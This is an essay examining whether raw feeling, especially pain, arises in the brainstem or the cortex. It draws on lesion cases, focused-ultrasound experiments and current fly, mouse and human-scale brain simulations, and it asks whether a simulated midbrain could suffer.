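Surgeons have known since Penfield's time that stimulating the surface of the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds but hardly ever causes pain. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that two neuroscientists take this as evidence that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem. White's similar argument about emotion faces the objection that one electrode is too crude. That objection is weaker here, because one electrode in the visual cortex is enough to make somebody see a flash.

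Part of the explanation is that Penfield's electrodes could not easily reach the insula, which is hidden beneath other parts of the cortex. Surgeons who have since placed electrodes in the back of the insula and nearby cortex have produced pain, often burning or stinging at a particular place on the body. Even there, most stimulation produces something else, such as warmth or tingling. The stimulation evidence is limited on both sides because current in the insula or the midbrain can also affect distant areas, so the stimulated spot may trigger a feeling without being where the feeling arises.

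Brain damage gives cortex-centred theorists stronger evidence about valence. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage around the insula, people recognise a pinprick as painful but do not seem to mind it, and some smile or laugh. Surgeons have also treated severe pain by cutting fibres in the frontal lobes or damaging part of the cingulate cortex, and some patients said the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. If pain's unpleasantness came entirely from the brainstem, damage to the cortex should not remove it so selectively.

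A subcortical theorist can reply that the cortex normally helps to drive or prolong brainstem activity, so losing it weakens a feeling produced elsewhere. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would then be consistent with both the loss and the survival of feeling after cortical damage. The patients' descriptions are also ambiguous, since people who no longer worry about a pain may still find it somewhat unpleasant.

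In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man who had lost feeling in his left hand after a stroke in the touch areas of his cortex. When they heated the hand with a laser, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling that he wanted to avoid, but he couldn't say what it was like or exactly where he felt it. Pain's unpleasantness therefore doesn't depend on the touch areas that specify its location. The case is evidence against placing all painful experience in the parietal cortex, but it fits Craig's account because the man still had an insula.

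### Losing the insula and cingulate

Craig's prediction fails in patients with damage to both insulae, who provide its most direct test. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel studied a man who had lost both insulae to a viral infection but still had bodily feelings, such as pain, and emotional ones. Boly and colleagues also accept that consciousness survives such damage, though they leave the insula out of their review.

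Another patient, Roger, lost even more of the areas usually associated with feeling. In 1980, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed most of his medial prefrontal cortex and, according to Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain*, left only about 10 percent of his insula and 1 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex. He lost his senses of taste and smell and had great difficulty forming new memories, but he recognised himself in a mirror and could tell his own touch from someone else's. He also joked with a researcher who asked permission to tickle his armpits.

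In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported how Roger, whose insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala were damaged, experienced pain. He said that painful stimuli hurt, and his face, voice, movements and bodily responses were consistent with this, though his reactions were sometimes excessive. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that these three regions are not necessary for the suffering in pain and may do more to regulate it than to produce it.

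Roger's case is hard to reconcile with those of people who stop minding pain after much smaller injuries. One possible explanation is that his brain had decades to reorganise. Another is that damage to one area can disrupt other, intact areas, as in the Sprague effect, so a sudden stroke may at first impair more functions than a long-standing injury does. Under either explanation, the view that pain can become unpleasant only in the insula or anterior cingulate still fails.

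The anterior cingulate may instead contribute more to the motivation that normally accompanies feeling. Damage there can leave people silent and still, though their eyes follow whoever is examining them. According to Boly and colleagues, patients who recover typically say that they were conscious but had no motivation to respond. Freeman (2026), in *The Tantalizing Possibility Of Locating Consciousness In The Brain*, describes one of Damasio's patients, who spent hours deciding between two appointment times after prefrontal damage that left his intellect intact. The damage had disrupted the emotional signals that normally make one option seem better than another. Patients like these may still have feelings that no longer guide what they do, so their indecision or inaction is weak evidence about where valence is felt.

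These patients are strong evidence against Craig's account but much weaker evidence against cortex-centred theories in general. Both men kept large areas of cortex, including most of Boly and colleagues' hot zone. A workspace theorist can say that other areas took over, since the workspace has many hubs. Testing the general view may require people with damage to most of the cortex, and they usually can't describe what they feel.

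### Whether a feeling can be unconscious

Solms answers the evidence from vision by arguing that feeling, unlike seeing, can't be unconscious. He told Scientific American that if researchers had begun with feeling, "there would have been no mystery to begin with".

The contrast between seeing, which can be unconscious, and feeling, which can't, is mostly verbal. A person with blindsight who steers round an obstacle sees it in the sense that he responds to it, but not in the sense that he has a visual experience of it. Solms uses "feeling" only for experience, and visual experience can't be unconscious either. A fair comparison would be between unconscious processing of sights and unconscious processing of threats, needs and injuries. We can't rule out the second kind by refusing to call it feeling.

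Solms could still make the factual claim that an animal feels something whenever its midbrain prioritizes a need and guides action under uncertainty. Winkielman's experiment is mild evidence against the broader claim that anything that changes how people value a drink must be felt. But it doesn't refute Solms, because the hidden faces may not have changed which need the brain prioritized.

Researchers could test his claim by adapting the methods used to study blindsight. They might ask a person with cortical damage to choose between two levels of heat, say whether each was unpleasant, and bet on having chosen the milder one. If the person reliably avoided the more harmful heat, but the reports and bets were no better than chance, that would suggest the brain had valued the heat negatively without feeling. The result would bear on Solms's theory only if the choices were also too flexible to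 be explained by reflex or habit. If even people with very little cortex still reported unpleasantness in line with their choices, that would support the subcortical view.

### What focused ultrasound could settle

Magnetic stimulation can't directly reach deep structures in healthy people, and surgeons put electrodes there only in patients who need them. Transcranial focused ultrasound offers another way to change activity deep in the brain. A device sends sound waves through the skull so that they meet at a small target, where the pressure makes cells more or less active. The smallest possible focus is about one wavelength wide:

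$$\lambda = \frac{c}{f} = \frac{1500 \text{ metres per second}}{500{,}000 \text{ per second}} = 3 \text{ millimetres}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of sound in tissue and $f$ is the frequency. Higher frequencies would give a smaller focus, but the skull absorbs more of them. In practice the skull also distorts the waves, and some devices produce a focus tens of millimetres long.

Daniel Freeman and Matthias Michel disagree about where consciousness arises, though they wrote a plan together, with Brian Odegaard and Seung-Schik Yoo, for using ultrasound in consciousness research. Freeman, unlike Michel, suggests in the MIT News article *This new tool could tell us how consciousness works* that pain may be subcortical. Their plan uses a simplified pain circuit to show why the question is hard to settle. The anterior cingulate and the PAG send signals to each other, and pain might depend on activity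 in either area or in both. Stimulating one changes activity in the other, so causing pain this way can't distinguish the three possibilities. Researchers would have to excite one area while suppressing the other, or compare the timing of their effects.

The table begins with the result that would most impress Michel and sets it beside others that the theories suggest.

| Result | What it would favour |
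|---|---|
| Exciting the PAG restores pain lost through cortical damage | Subcortical theories, strongly if little pain-related cortex survives |
| Exciting the PAG causes distress, which disappears when researchers suppress the insula and cingulate | Cortex-centred theories, moderately |
| Suppressing most of the PAG leaves pain just as unpleasant | Theories that do not place pain in the PAG |
| Suppressing the cingulate reduces pain | Neither, because the cingulate also influences the PAG |

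The subcortical theory is harder to refute than the cortical one. If suppressing the cortex stops people reporting pain, Solms or Merker could say that the pain continues below the cortex but people can no longer notice or describe it. They would find it harder to explain clear reports of undiminished pain while the PAG was suppressed, though a theory centred on the parabrachial nucleus or the superior colliculus could survive even that result. Suppressing the entire upper brainstem would not help decide between the theories, since both sides expect that to end consciousness.

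The experiments so far have mostly tested cortical targets. *Neuromodulation effects of low-intensity transcranial focused ultrasound in human*, a systematic review, covers four studies that compared real with sham ultrasound. Aiming ultrasound at the back of the insula or the dorsal anterior cingulate reduced pain from heat, but aiming it at the front of the insula did not. Medical Xpress reports that one insula study heated the backs of 23 healthy volunteers' hands. These results support a role for the back of the insula in pain but fit poorly with the idea that feeling arises mainly in the front of the insula.

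In a study of 25 volunteers, *Revisiting the role of S1 in acute pain perception*, Zadeh, Masoud and colleagues found that aiming ultrasound at the brain's main touch area lowered the temperature at which heat began to feel painful by 0.6°C. So the touch area affects how readily people feel pain, which both sides already accept.

*Multi-focal ultrasound neuromodulation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (Clarke, Mugglestone and colleagues, May 2026) reports a larger experiment on the cingulate. Thirty-two healthy volunteers had one session of real ultrasound and one of sham, without being told which was which. They rated the pain from a cold stimulus on the right hand during stimulation and again about 28 and 55 minutes afterwards. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the sessions at any of the three times. In an exploratory analysis, pain fell about 8 points more between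 the last two ratings after real ultrasound than after sham (p = 0.043).

Clarke and colleagues also report that colder stimuli hurt more in the sham session, by about 4 points per degree, but not after real ultrasound. That might mean the ultrasound disrupted how the brain converts temperature into pain, but a rough comparison of the two slopes from their published confidence intervals gives a p value of about 0.06, so the difference is uncertain. The analysis also treated three ratings from each person as independent. Most importantly for the question of feeling, the volunteers rated the pain's intensity, and people with damage to the cingulate may find pain less unpleasant while still judging it just as intense.

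*Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (Hopkins, Cain and colleagues, October 2026) gave better evidence that ultrasound can affect nearby deep structures separately. Twenty-seven volunteers pressed a button whenever a counter appeared. After ultrasound aimed at the central thalamus, their responses were about 9 milliseconds slower than after sham stimulation, and the odds of a lapse in attention were 1.64 times as high. Ultrasound aimed at the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, did not have these effects but made people less responsive to things on the opposite side. This confirms that the central thalamus helps maintain arousal, though the volunteers did not report on pain or mood.

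Michel's test would be harder because the ultrasound must excite the PAG strongly enough to restore a missing experience. Researchers can't yet do this reliably even in the visual cortex. In one study, ultrasound aimed there made people see a diffuse light, but participants in a later study saw nothing. Freeman and Michel plan to start with the visual cortex and then move to frontal areas.

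## What present brain simulations contain

What laboratories have already built determines how much the disagreement between cortex-centred and subcortical theories matters today. The simulations of 2025 and 2026 include whole fruit fly brains, a whole mouse cortex and a model with as many neurons as a human brain. On a subcortical theory, a simulation would be a concern if it contained circuits for arousal, bodily needs or pain that worked roughly as they do in the animal. Several simulations contain circuits of these kinds in some form, but none of the large ones reproduces how they work.

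### A fruit fly in a virtual body

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. He reported "91% behavior accuracy" using a wiring map, the number of synapses in each connection, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple neuron model.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which appeared two days later, makes more modest claims. The fly's brain is a model of about 140,000 neurons that Philip Shiu and colleagues described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust lands on them, and then eats. A few neurons that carry signals out of the brain set the fly's speed and direction, but separate controllers,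 trained to imitate real flies, move its legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body.

Eon Systems lists internal state, learning and hormonal changes among the features largely missing from the simulated fly. Hunger changes how a living fly responds to sugar, but the simulated fly approaches food without any hunger.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted a preprint about a "digital sphinx". According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they had controlled a virtual fly body with a network based on the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons and no legs. A decoder translated the network's activity into leg movements, and the researchers trained the decoder by trial and error to match the movements of real flies. The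 virtual body then walked like a fly.

The sphinx shows the risk of inferring feeling from behaviour. Klein and Barron attribute experience to insects but not to nematodes, and anyone who judged the sphinx by its walk would wrongly class it with the insects. Similarly, a builder could train a virtual rat's body to cower and squeal when connected to a network with no fear circuits. Conversely, a brain fragment in real distress could drive a body that looks calm if the decoder ignored the relevant signals.

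More demonstrations followed in September 2026, when Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Within days, programmers had trained networks based on it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports. One Reddit user worried that people were torturing the fly.

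Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the virtual fly brain demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensing to movement through the fly's wiring. One network that seemed to play a rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input. Others added so much trainable software that the wiring map made little difference. Mineault concludes that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His findings remove the behavioural reason for thinking they are, but can't show what a network with a fly's wiring might feel.

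### A fly without trained parts

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wiring itself contributes in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, without any training. Two fixed rules connect the network to the body, one for the senses and one for the legs. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. It reached only 18 percent when the team shuffled the connections between neurons while keeping the number each neuron had. Unlike the sphinx's decoder, which could make almost any network look competent, these rules worked poorly with the wrong wiring.

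Some defensive circuits also work in this model. Cells that respond to an approaching object excite the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. But the giant fibre fails to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron, because the map omits the electrical synapses that also join the two in a living fly. When the team added a substitute connection by hand, the giant fibre activated the motor neuron.

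The model's "valence" is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. A hand-written rule uses it to turn the simulated fly towards or away from a smell. Training lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, and the fly began to avoid a smell it had previously approached. The experimenters imposed the punishment signal that drove this learning, rather than generating it through a simulated pain pathway. When they removed the mushroom body, the structure that normally supplies the balance, setting the valence to 1.44 by hand fully restored the fly's approach. Because a single hand-set number was enough to produce this behaviour, the behaviour is not evidence that anything felt good or bad.

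### What simple neurons leave out

Minnick and colleagues and Eon both use integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold. In Minnick and colleagues' version,

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

- $v$ is the neuron's voltage and $v_0$ its resting value, −52 millivolts.
- $g$ is the input from other neurons. Each synapse that receives a spike changes it by 0.275 millivolts, up or down.
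- $\tau_m$ and $\tau_s$, 20 and 5 milliseconds, set how quickly the voltage responds and the input fades.

The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to its resting voltage. By these equations, one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, so about 160 must act together to make a resting neuron fire. The rise peaks after 9 milliseconds, and by 100 milliseconds it has fallen to 1.4 percent of its peak.

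Arousal and emotion depend heavily on slower signals. Noradrenaline and serotonin can change how readily a cell responds for seconds or minutes without making it fire. Neuropeptides can drift to cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them, so even a perfect wiring map would miss some of their effects. Hormones reach the brain through the blood. In the integrate-and-fire fly simulation, a serotonin cell can only briefly excite or inhibit its targets, like any other cell.

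A thirsty fly extends its mouthparts when it tastes water. Neither Shiu and colleagues' model nor Minnick and colleagues' model includes a level of thirst that can change, so each responds to water in a fixed way. Water always activates the neuron that extends the mouthparts in the first model and never does in the second.

The central complex, a key structure in the insect version of the midbrain theory, also works poorly in the untrained model. When the team activated three of its divisions one at a time, none evoked activity in other regions. Most of these divisions' outgoing connections are inhibitory, and the network has no spontaneous activity for them to suppress.

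Loops between neurons can sustain a simulated state even if each signal is brief. In the untuned fly model, a weak odour input activates two-thirds of the cells that normally encode odours, and they remain active after the input ends. In a living fly, only 5 to 10 percent respond to a given odour. The excess arises largely because one class of synapse is set too strong in the model. Persistent activity in a simulation can therefore be a modelling error rather than the equivalent of a mood.

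Programmers could add slow-acting chemicals to these equations fairly easily, but it is harder to determine which cells release them, which cells have the receptors and how long the effects last. Zanichelli and colleagues found that researchers still largely omit neuromodulation from brain models, and that measuring these chemicals across a brain is even harder than recording its electrical activity.

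### The larval zebrafish

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in nearly all of its brain. It is also a vertebrate, with a hypothalamus, raphe nuclei and a locus coeruleus. Work on it is still mostly mapping and recording. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that software had traced the neurons in several larval brains and that people were still correcting the errors. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and activity from the same fish, which would let a builder check a simulation against the animal it copies.

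The fish also shows why a map of neurons may not be enough. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues put larvae in a virtual world where swimming did not move them forward. After repeated failures, the fish gave up for a while. Noradrenaline cells signalled each failure, but glia, cells that do not fire spikes as neurons do, accumulated these signals and triggered the pause. An observer might compare giving up with despair, and a model made only of neurons would have to produce the behaviour in some other way. The female fly simulation contains 6,281 glia, but it treats them as ordinary integrate-and-fire neurons.

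### The largest simulations

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and partners in Japan presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Its neurons are far more detailed than the fly's. The program divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and tracks the electrical activity in each compartment. Simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

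The model has no brainstem or hypothalamus, so it cannot suffer if suffering depends on subcortical circuits. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that it also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. Their model is much larger than the mouse model and, unlike it, includes a brainstem, so it nominally contains every human circuit for arousal, fear and pain.

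The simulated brainstem contains little more than the right number of cells in roughly the right places. Feng and colleagues used scans to divide the brain into small blocks, filled every block with integrate-and-fire neurons, and generated the individual synapses at random to match the average strength of connections between blocks. The blocks outside the cortex hold about 46 million neurons each on average. The human locus coeruleus has only tens of thousands, so its distinctive wiring would be lost within a single block. The synapses never change, and random background input could keep the simulated cortex active whatever the brainstem did. The activity they plot comes from 5,638 neurons in the touch cortex, so it provides no evidence that the simulated brainstem works like a real one.

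### Models of single brainstem circuits

The most faithful models of the brainstem are much smaller. In 1991 Jeffrey Smith, Jack Feldman and colleagues traced the rhythm of breathing to the preBötzinger complex, a cluster of a few thousand cells in the medulla. Robert Butera, John Rinzel and Smith modelled its cells in 1999 with a slow sodium current:

$$I = \bar{g}\, m_\infty(V)\, h\, (V - E), \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{h_\infty(V) - h}{\tau_h(V)}$$

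Here $V$ is the cell's voltage, $\bar{g}$ is the maximum conductance, $m_\infty$ is the share of channels that the voltage opens, $E$ is the voltage at which the current would stop, and $h$ is the share of channels still available. Between breaths, $h$ recovers towards its resting level $h_\infty$, the current grows and the cell begins a burst of spikes. The burst lowers $h$, which ends the burst. Because the time constant $\tau_h$ can be up to 10 seconds, the cycle is slow enough to pace breathing. Cells that excite one another burst together.

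This model includes a slow process that the integrate-and-fire fly lacks, and it reproduces rhythms recorded in slices of living brainstem. Researchers still dispute how much the living animal depends on this current. In 2017 Casey Diekman, Peter Thomas and Christopher Wilson added lungs and blood oxygen to the model, so that low oxygen increased the drive to breathe. Their simulation therefore detects a bodily need and responds to it. But it has only one need and one possible response, so on Merker's or Solms's theory a feeling of breathlessness would serve no function in it.

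In living animals, the preBötzinger complex affects arousal as well as breathing rhythm. In 2017, Kevin Yackle and colleagues destroyed fewer than 200 preBötzinger cells in mice. The mice kept breathing but became unusually calm, because these cells normally excite the locus coeruleus. A simulation that copied the whole cluster for its rhythm would therefore also include part of the arousal circuit, though that part would have no effect on arousal unless it were connected to the rest.

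The model of the sleep-wake switch is simpler still, with two populations of neurons and no individual cells. Solms's agent has several competing needs, but it doesn't copy any animal's circuits. Nobody has yet built a detailed simulation of a mammal's midbrain and hypothalamus that regulates several needs at once.

### Fewer neurons, more kinds of neuron

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in mouse and human brains by dissolving the tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it.

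| Part | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 14 million | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 42 million | 69 billion |
| Everything else | 15 million | 0.7 billion |
| Whole brain | 71 million | 86 billion |

Arkhipov's figure of 10 million for the mouse cortex is lower partly because these counts include the hippocampus. "Everything else", which covers the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal ganglia, makes up about a fifth of the mouse's neurons but less than 1 percent of a human's. Simulating all of it would take about as many neurons as simulating the cortex in the mouse, but less than a twentieth as many in humans. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain of 6 billion detailed neurons would fit on Fugaku, and the human "everything else" is about a ninth of that size. Single circuits such as the PAG are much smaller, so many ordinary laboratories could run them.

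These few neurons are unusually varied. In 2023 Zizhen Yao and colleagues measured which genes were active in about 4 million cells from across the mouse brain and sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters. The lower parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain (the medulla, pons and cerebellum), contained more types of neuron than the upper parts, and those types were more similar to one another. The same year, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues studied more than 3 million human brain cells and found similarly high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. Neighbouring clusters can differ only slightly, so the number of types depends partly on how finely researchers divide the cells.

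This variety makes subcortical circuits hard to simulate accurately. Modellers can build much of a cortex by repeating a similar layered circuit, as the human-scale model does. But in the hypothalamus, neighbouring cells can have opposite effects on behaviour, and many release several transmitters and peptides. Each cell type may need its own firing properties and receptors, and electron microscope images of the wiring show little about either.

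Failures can be easier to notice in subcortical models than in cortical ones. A simulated breathing circuit that stops is plainly wrong, while an error in a patch of cortex may have no visible effect. But a good rhythm or a timely escape shows only that a circuit's output is normal, and several different mechanisms can produce the same output. Subcortical fragments usually take less computing power to run than the cortex, at least in humans, but are harder to get right. A laboratory could soon have a midbrain model that runs on modest hardware and behaves convincingly, and still have no good way to tell whether its slow chemistry resembles the animal's.

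## Would a simulated brain part feel what the living part feels?

A convincing midbrain model could suffer only if several separate claims were all true. Together they form this argument:

1. Some system below the cortex is enough for feeling in a living animal.
2. What matters for feeling is how that system is organised, and a program can share its organisation.
3. The system can still feel without its connections to the rest of the brain.
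4. It doesn't need a real body.
5. The simulation copies the features that matter.

If all five premises are true, running the simulation risks causing suffering. But even if each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent. Evidence from decorticate animals gives limited support to the first premise, mainly for a system that joins the midbrain to the hypothalamus, thalamus and basal ganglia. The other four premises raise different questions.

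### Can a program share what matters?

In a well-known thought experiment used to argue for the second premise, silicon parts replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each part responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if their experience faded while they went on describing it as before. The argument's conclusion is that the silicon brain would have the same experiences.

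*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) reviews several objections. Ned Block replies that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove, because if experience depends on living tissue, it would change as the tissue disappeared, and the person might not notice. Rosa Cao doubts that suitable silicon parts could exist. Neurons use nitric oxide, for example, which passes freely through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop harmful chemicals building up inside them, which would tie their signals to their own survival.

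A simulation avoids some of these difficulties because it can represent nitric oxide spreading through simulated tissue. Seth accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism, at least approximately, but he doubts that simulating the mechanisms of consciousness would produce consciousness. "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," he writes. But a computer running a chess program does play chess. The disagreement is over whether suffering is more like rain, which requires water, or more like chess, which requires only the right moves. Seth correctly points out that anyone who imagines a simulated person feeling wet in a simulated storm has assumed that computation is enough for experience, but comparing experience to rain assumes that it is not enough.

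*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 objections to digital consciousness partly by how much each would rule out. The table applies four of them to a simulated PAG.

| Objection | What feeling would require | What follows for a PAG simulated on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological complexity | Closely linked processes within cells, between cells and across the brain | Feeling is unlikely without extreme detail, but possible |
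| Life is fundamental | A system that produces and maintains itself | Copying the computation is not enough |
| Analog processing | Continuously varying physical quantities | No feeling, though other hardware might allow it |
| Integrated information theory | Physical parts with the right effects on one another | Little or no feeling, whatever the program |

If the last objection is right, a simulated PAG could match the original's activity exactly and still feel nothing, because the processor running it has a different physical structure. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example of three networks, each with three units, that count inputs and signal after every eighth. The networks step through matching sequences of states, yet under integrated information theory two of them have different amounts of integration and the third counts as two separate systems. Only the complexity objection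 gets weaker as the simulation gets more detailed.

### Why theorists of bodily feeling doubt software

Solms and colleagues list Damasio and Seth among the scientists who share their view that affect is the most basic form of consciousness. But Solms, Damasio and Seth draw different conclusions about machines. Solms and colleagues describe the brain as a system in which digital spikes carry signals and the arousal system continuously adjusts their effects. They argue that, under functionalist assumptions, their agent is no more "mere computation" than a brain is.

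The Common Reader's *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* quotes Damasio's contrary view that "brains alone cannot generate feelings." IAI's *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking* similarly ties feeling to the struggle to stay alive, which current AI devices do not face. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on autopoiesis, a process computers lack, in which a living cell continually rebuilds its own components and boundary.

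Theorists who accept one of the first two premises often have reason to doubt the other. Damasio supports the first but gives reasons to doubt that software could feel. Birch describes global workspace theory and several of its rivals as computational, so many cortex-centred theorists have reason to accept the second premise while rejecting the first. Solms is unusual in accepting both.

Suppose somebody gives each premise a 50 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 25 percent. But if the second has only a 20 percent chance when the first is true, the chance of both is 10 percent. How closely the premises are related depends on why a person believes the first. Someone who thinks the brainstem feels because it regulates a living body should doubt that a program could feel. There is less reason for that doubt if the belief is based on the play and learning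 of decorticate rats, because that evidence doesn't show that feeling depends on life.

Solms and colleagues claim that Seth has conceded much of their case. They read him as saying that robots that had to maintain their energy and structure would be artificially alive and conscious. But Seth says that such robots could have real, non-biological forms of homeostasis but not autopoiesis. He also argues that artificial consciousness would require machines that are in some sense alive, which does not mean that every such machine would be conscious. Solms and colleagues respond that autopoiesis can be engineered too, citing work by Friston. However, Friston simulated particles on a computer in that work, which again raises the question of whether a simulation of life has what matters about life.

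Both sides also rely on the free energy principle. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues that it is a poor foundation. He agrees with Seth that biology matters, but denies that animals act mainly to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in his den for years, but has to leave it to mate. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea and get no feedback on whether the timing was good. Solms could treat mating as another need that the spider expects to meet. That would keep the mathematics intact, but the theory would explain less about what animals do, because almost any behaviour could count as reducing uncertainty. If Godfrey-Smith is right, both Solms's recipe for artificial feeling and Seth's positive case against it are weaker.

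In another reply to Seth, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, also a reply to Seth, adds that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it hard to set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Both replies leave more room for feeling in unusual machines, but neither shows that an ordinary digital simulation has the relevant properties.

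### Would a simulated body be enough?

The online essay *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* claims that an emulation need not simulate bodily processes, only the computation that produces mental states. It assumes functionalism and argues that a physical sensation matters morally only because of the mental state it produces. That is a good reason to care about mental states, but it doesn't show that a brain part can produce them without signals from a body. The hypothalamus and PAG mainly regulate the body, so leaving the body out of an emulation may also leave out part of the computation.

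False signals about the body can still cause feelings. When surgeons stimulated the PAG, patients felt close to death though their bodies were in no such danger. Someone building an emulation could likewise supply false signals of suffocation or injury by simulating a body. Seth accepts that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be enough too. But the patients who were stimulated had living brains, so their reports do not show that a brain can feel without being alive.

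A simulated body answers only some of Damasio's objections. He told Nautilus that robots don't face hunger or thirst, and that a computer with electricity is not at risk of dying. A programmer can add hunger, thirst and a point at which the simulated animal dies. Solms and colleagues say their agent moves "toward its own oblivion" when it misjudges its needs. But the computer itself would be unharmed, and the programmer could restart the agent from a saved copy. It isn't obvious why this would prevent suffering, since a person whom doctors could always revive would still find suffocation horrible.

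Damasio also stresses that a living body grows, ages and dies, while a robot can be switched off and on again and work as before. But he told Nautilus that an AI with a vulnerable body could develop consciousness, though it would differ from ours. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed making machines from soft materials that could sense damage to themselves. Their paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argues that an intelligent agent should have its own goal of self-preservation. Damasio is less opposed to feeling machines than some of his remarks suggest, but these proposals concern physical robots more than software.

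Seth's objection is harder to answer because it applies to each cell. A living neuron maintains itself while it helps to regulate the body, and giving simulated neurons a simulated body would not make them maintain themselves in this way. The simulated body matters most on a view like Solms's, which requires a system that regulates needs but does not require living material. On that view, adding a body could make a brainstem model suffer when it otherwise would not.

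### Living brainstem in a dish

Physiologists have kept pieces of brainstem working outside the body for decades. A slice of medulla less than a millimetre thick, taken from a newborn mouse or rat, can keep producing the rhythm that normally drives breathing if it includes the preBötzinger complex. Researchers usually add potassium to the surrounding fluid to make the cells more excitable. In 2000 Steven Lieske, Jan-Marino Ramirez and colleagues lowered the oxygen supply to such slices, and the rhythm changed to one resembling gasping, although the slices had no lungs attached and the change could not bring them any oxygen.

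There is little reason to think the gasping slice feels suffocated, even though it looks like tissue in distress. It comes from the medulla, part of the hindbrain, and Birch finds no good evidence for theories that place sentience there. In an awake animal, the need for air competes with other needs in the midbrain for control of behaviour, and on Merker's theory this competition is why the animal feels short of air. The slice produces only one rhythm and has no competing needs. It shows that a circuit can keep its rhythm after isolation, whereas an isolated hemisphere cannot keep its waking activity. But a feeling that depends on several circuits would not survive isolation in the same way.

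In the podcast *Conversation with Mark Solms and Chris Fields #4*, the biologist Michael Levin asks Solms whether the parabrachial complex would keep its special role in consciousness if someone moved it to a dish. Solms similarly replies that it would not, unless it remained in its usual loop. In the brain, the complex helps adjust how much weight other circuits give to their signals. The PAG then registers which needs remain unmet and prioritizes one of them, which affects the next adjustment.

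Levin wonders whether the tissue in the dish would receive no input or very strange input, since its cells would still have working receptors. Chris Fields, the third speaker, adds that experimenters would have to know the tissue's normal inputs very well to make it behave as it does in the body. Experimenters can already attempt something like this with whole brains, and Levin mentions experiments in which a lamprey's brain steered a small robot.

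Simulation makes it easier to replace missing inputs. A builder who had recorded the signals that normally reach a midbrain could feed them to a simulated one and let its outputs affect the signals it received next. The fragment would then be part of a feedback loop, even without the rest of the brain. The third premise is much more plausible for such a fragment than for one with no input.

A larger living preparation is harder to dismiss than the slice. In 2008 Hari Subramanian, Ron Balnave and Gert Holstege studied decerebrate cats, with the cut just in front of the midbrain. The cats were no longer under anaesthetic. When the team injected an excitatory chemical into the dorsolateral PAG, the cats breathed rapidly, as they do in fright and flight. Injections further to the side and below made them mew and hiss.

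Physiologists generally regard animals with this cut as unable to feel, so they are allowed to continue experiments on them without anaesthetic. If the midbrain can feel on its own, that practice is a serious mistake. The cats' hisses don't show whether they feel, because the brainstem can probably produce emotional sounds without emotion. Merker's theory gives no clear answer either, because the cats kept the colliculus and PAG but lost the hypothalamus, which supplies much of the information about needs.

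### Copying the right features

The fifth premise is difficult to check because theories differ on which features matter. A builder could train a network to give the same outputs as a PAG without copying how the PAG produces them. Campero and colleagues compare two methods of sorting a list, which give the same result through different steps. If feeling depends on the steps, the trained network may feel nothing, however well it imitates the PAG's outputs.

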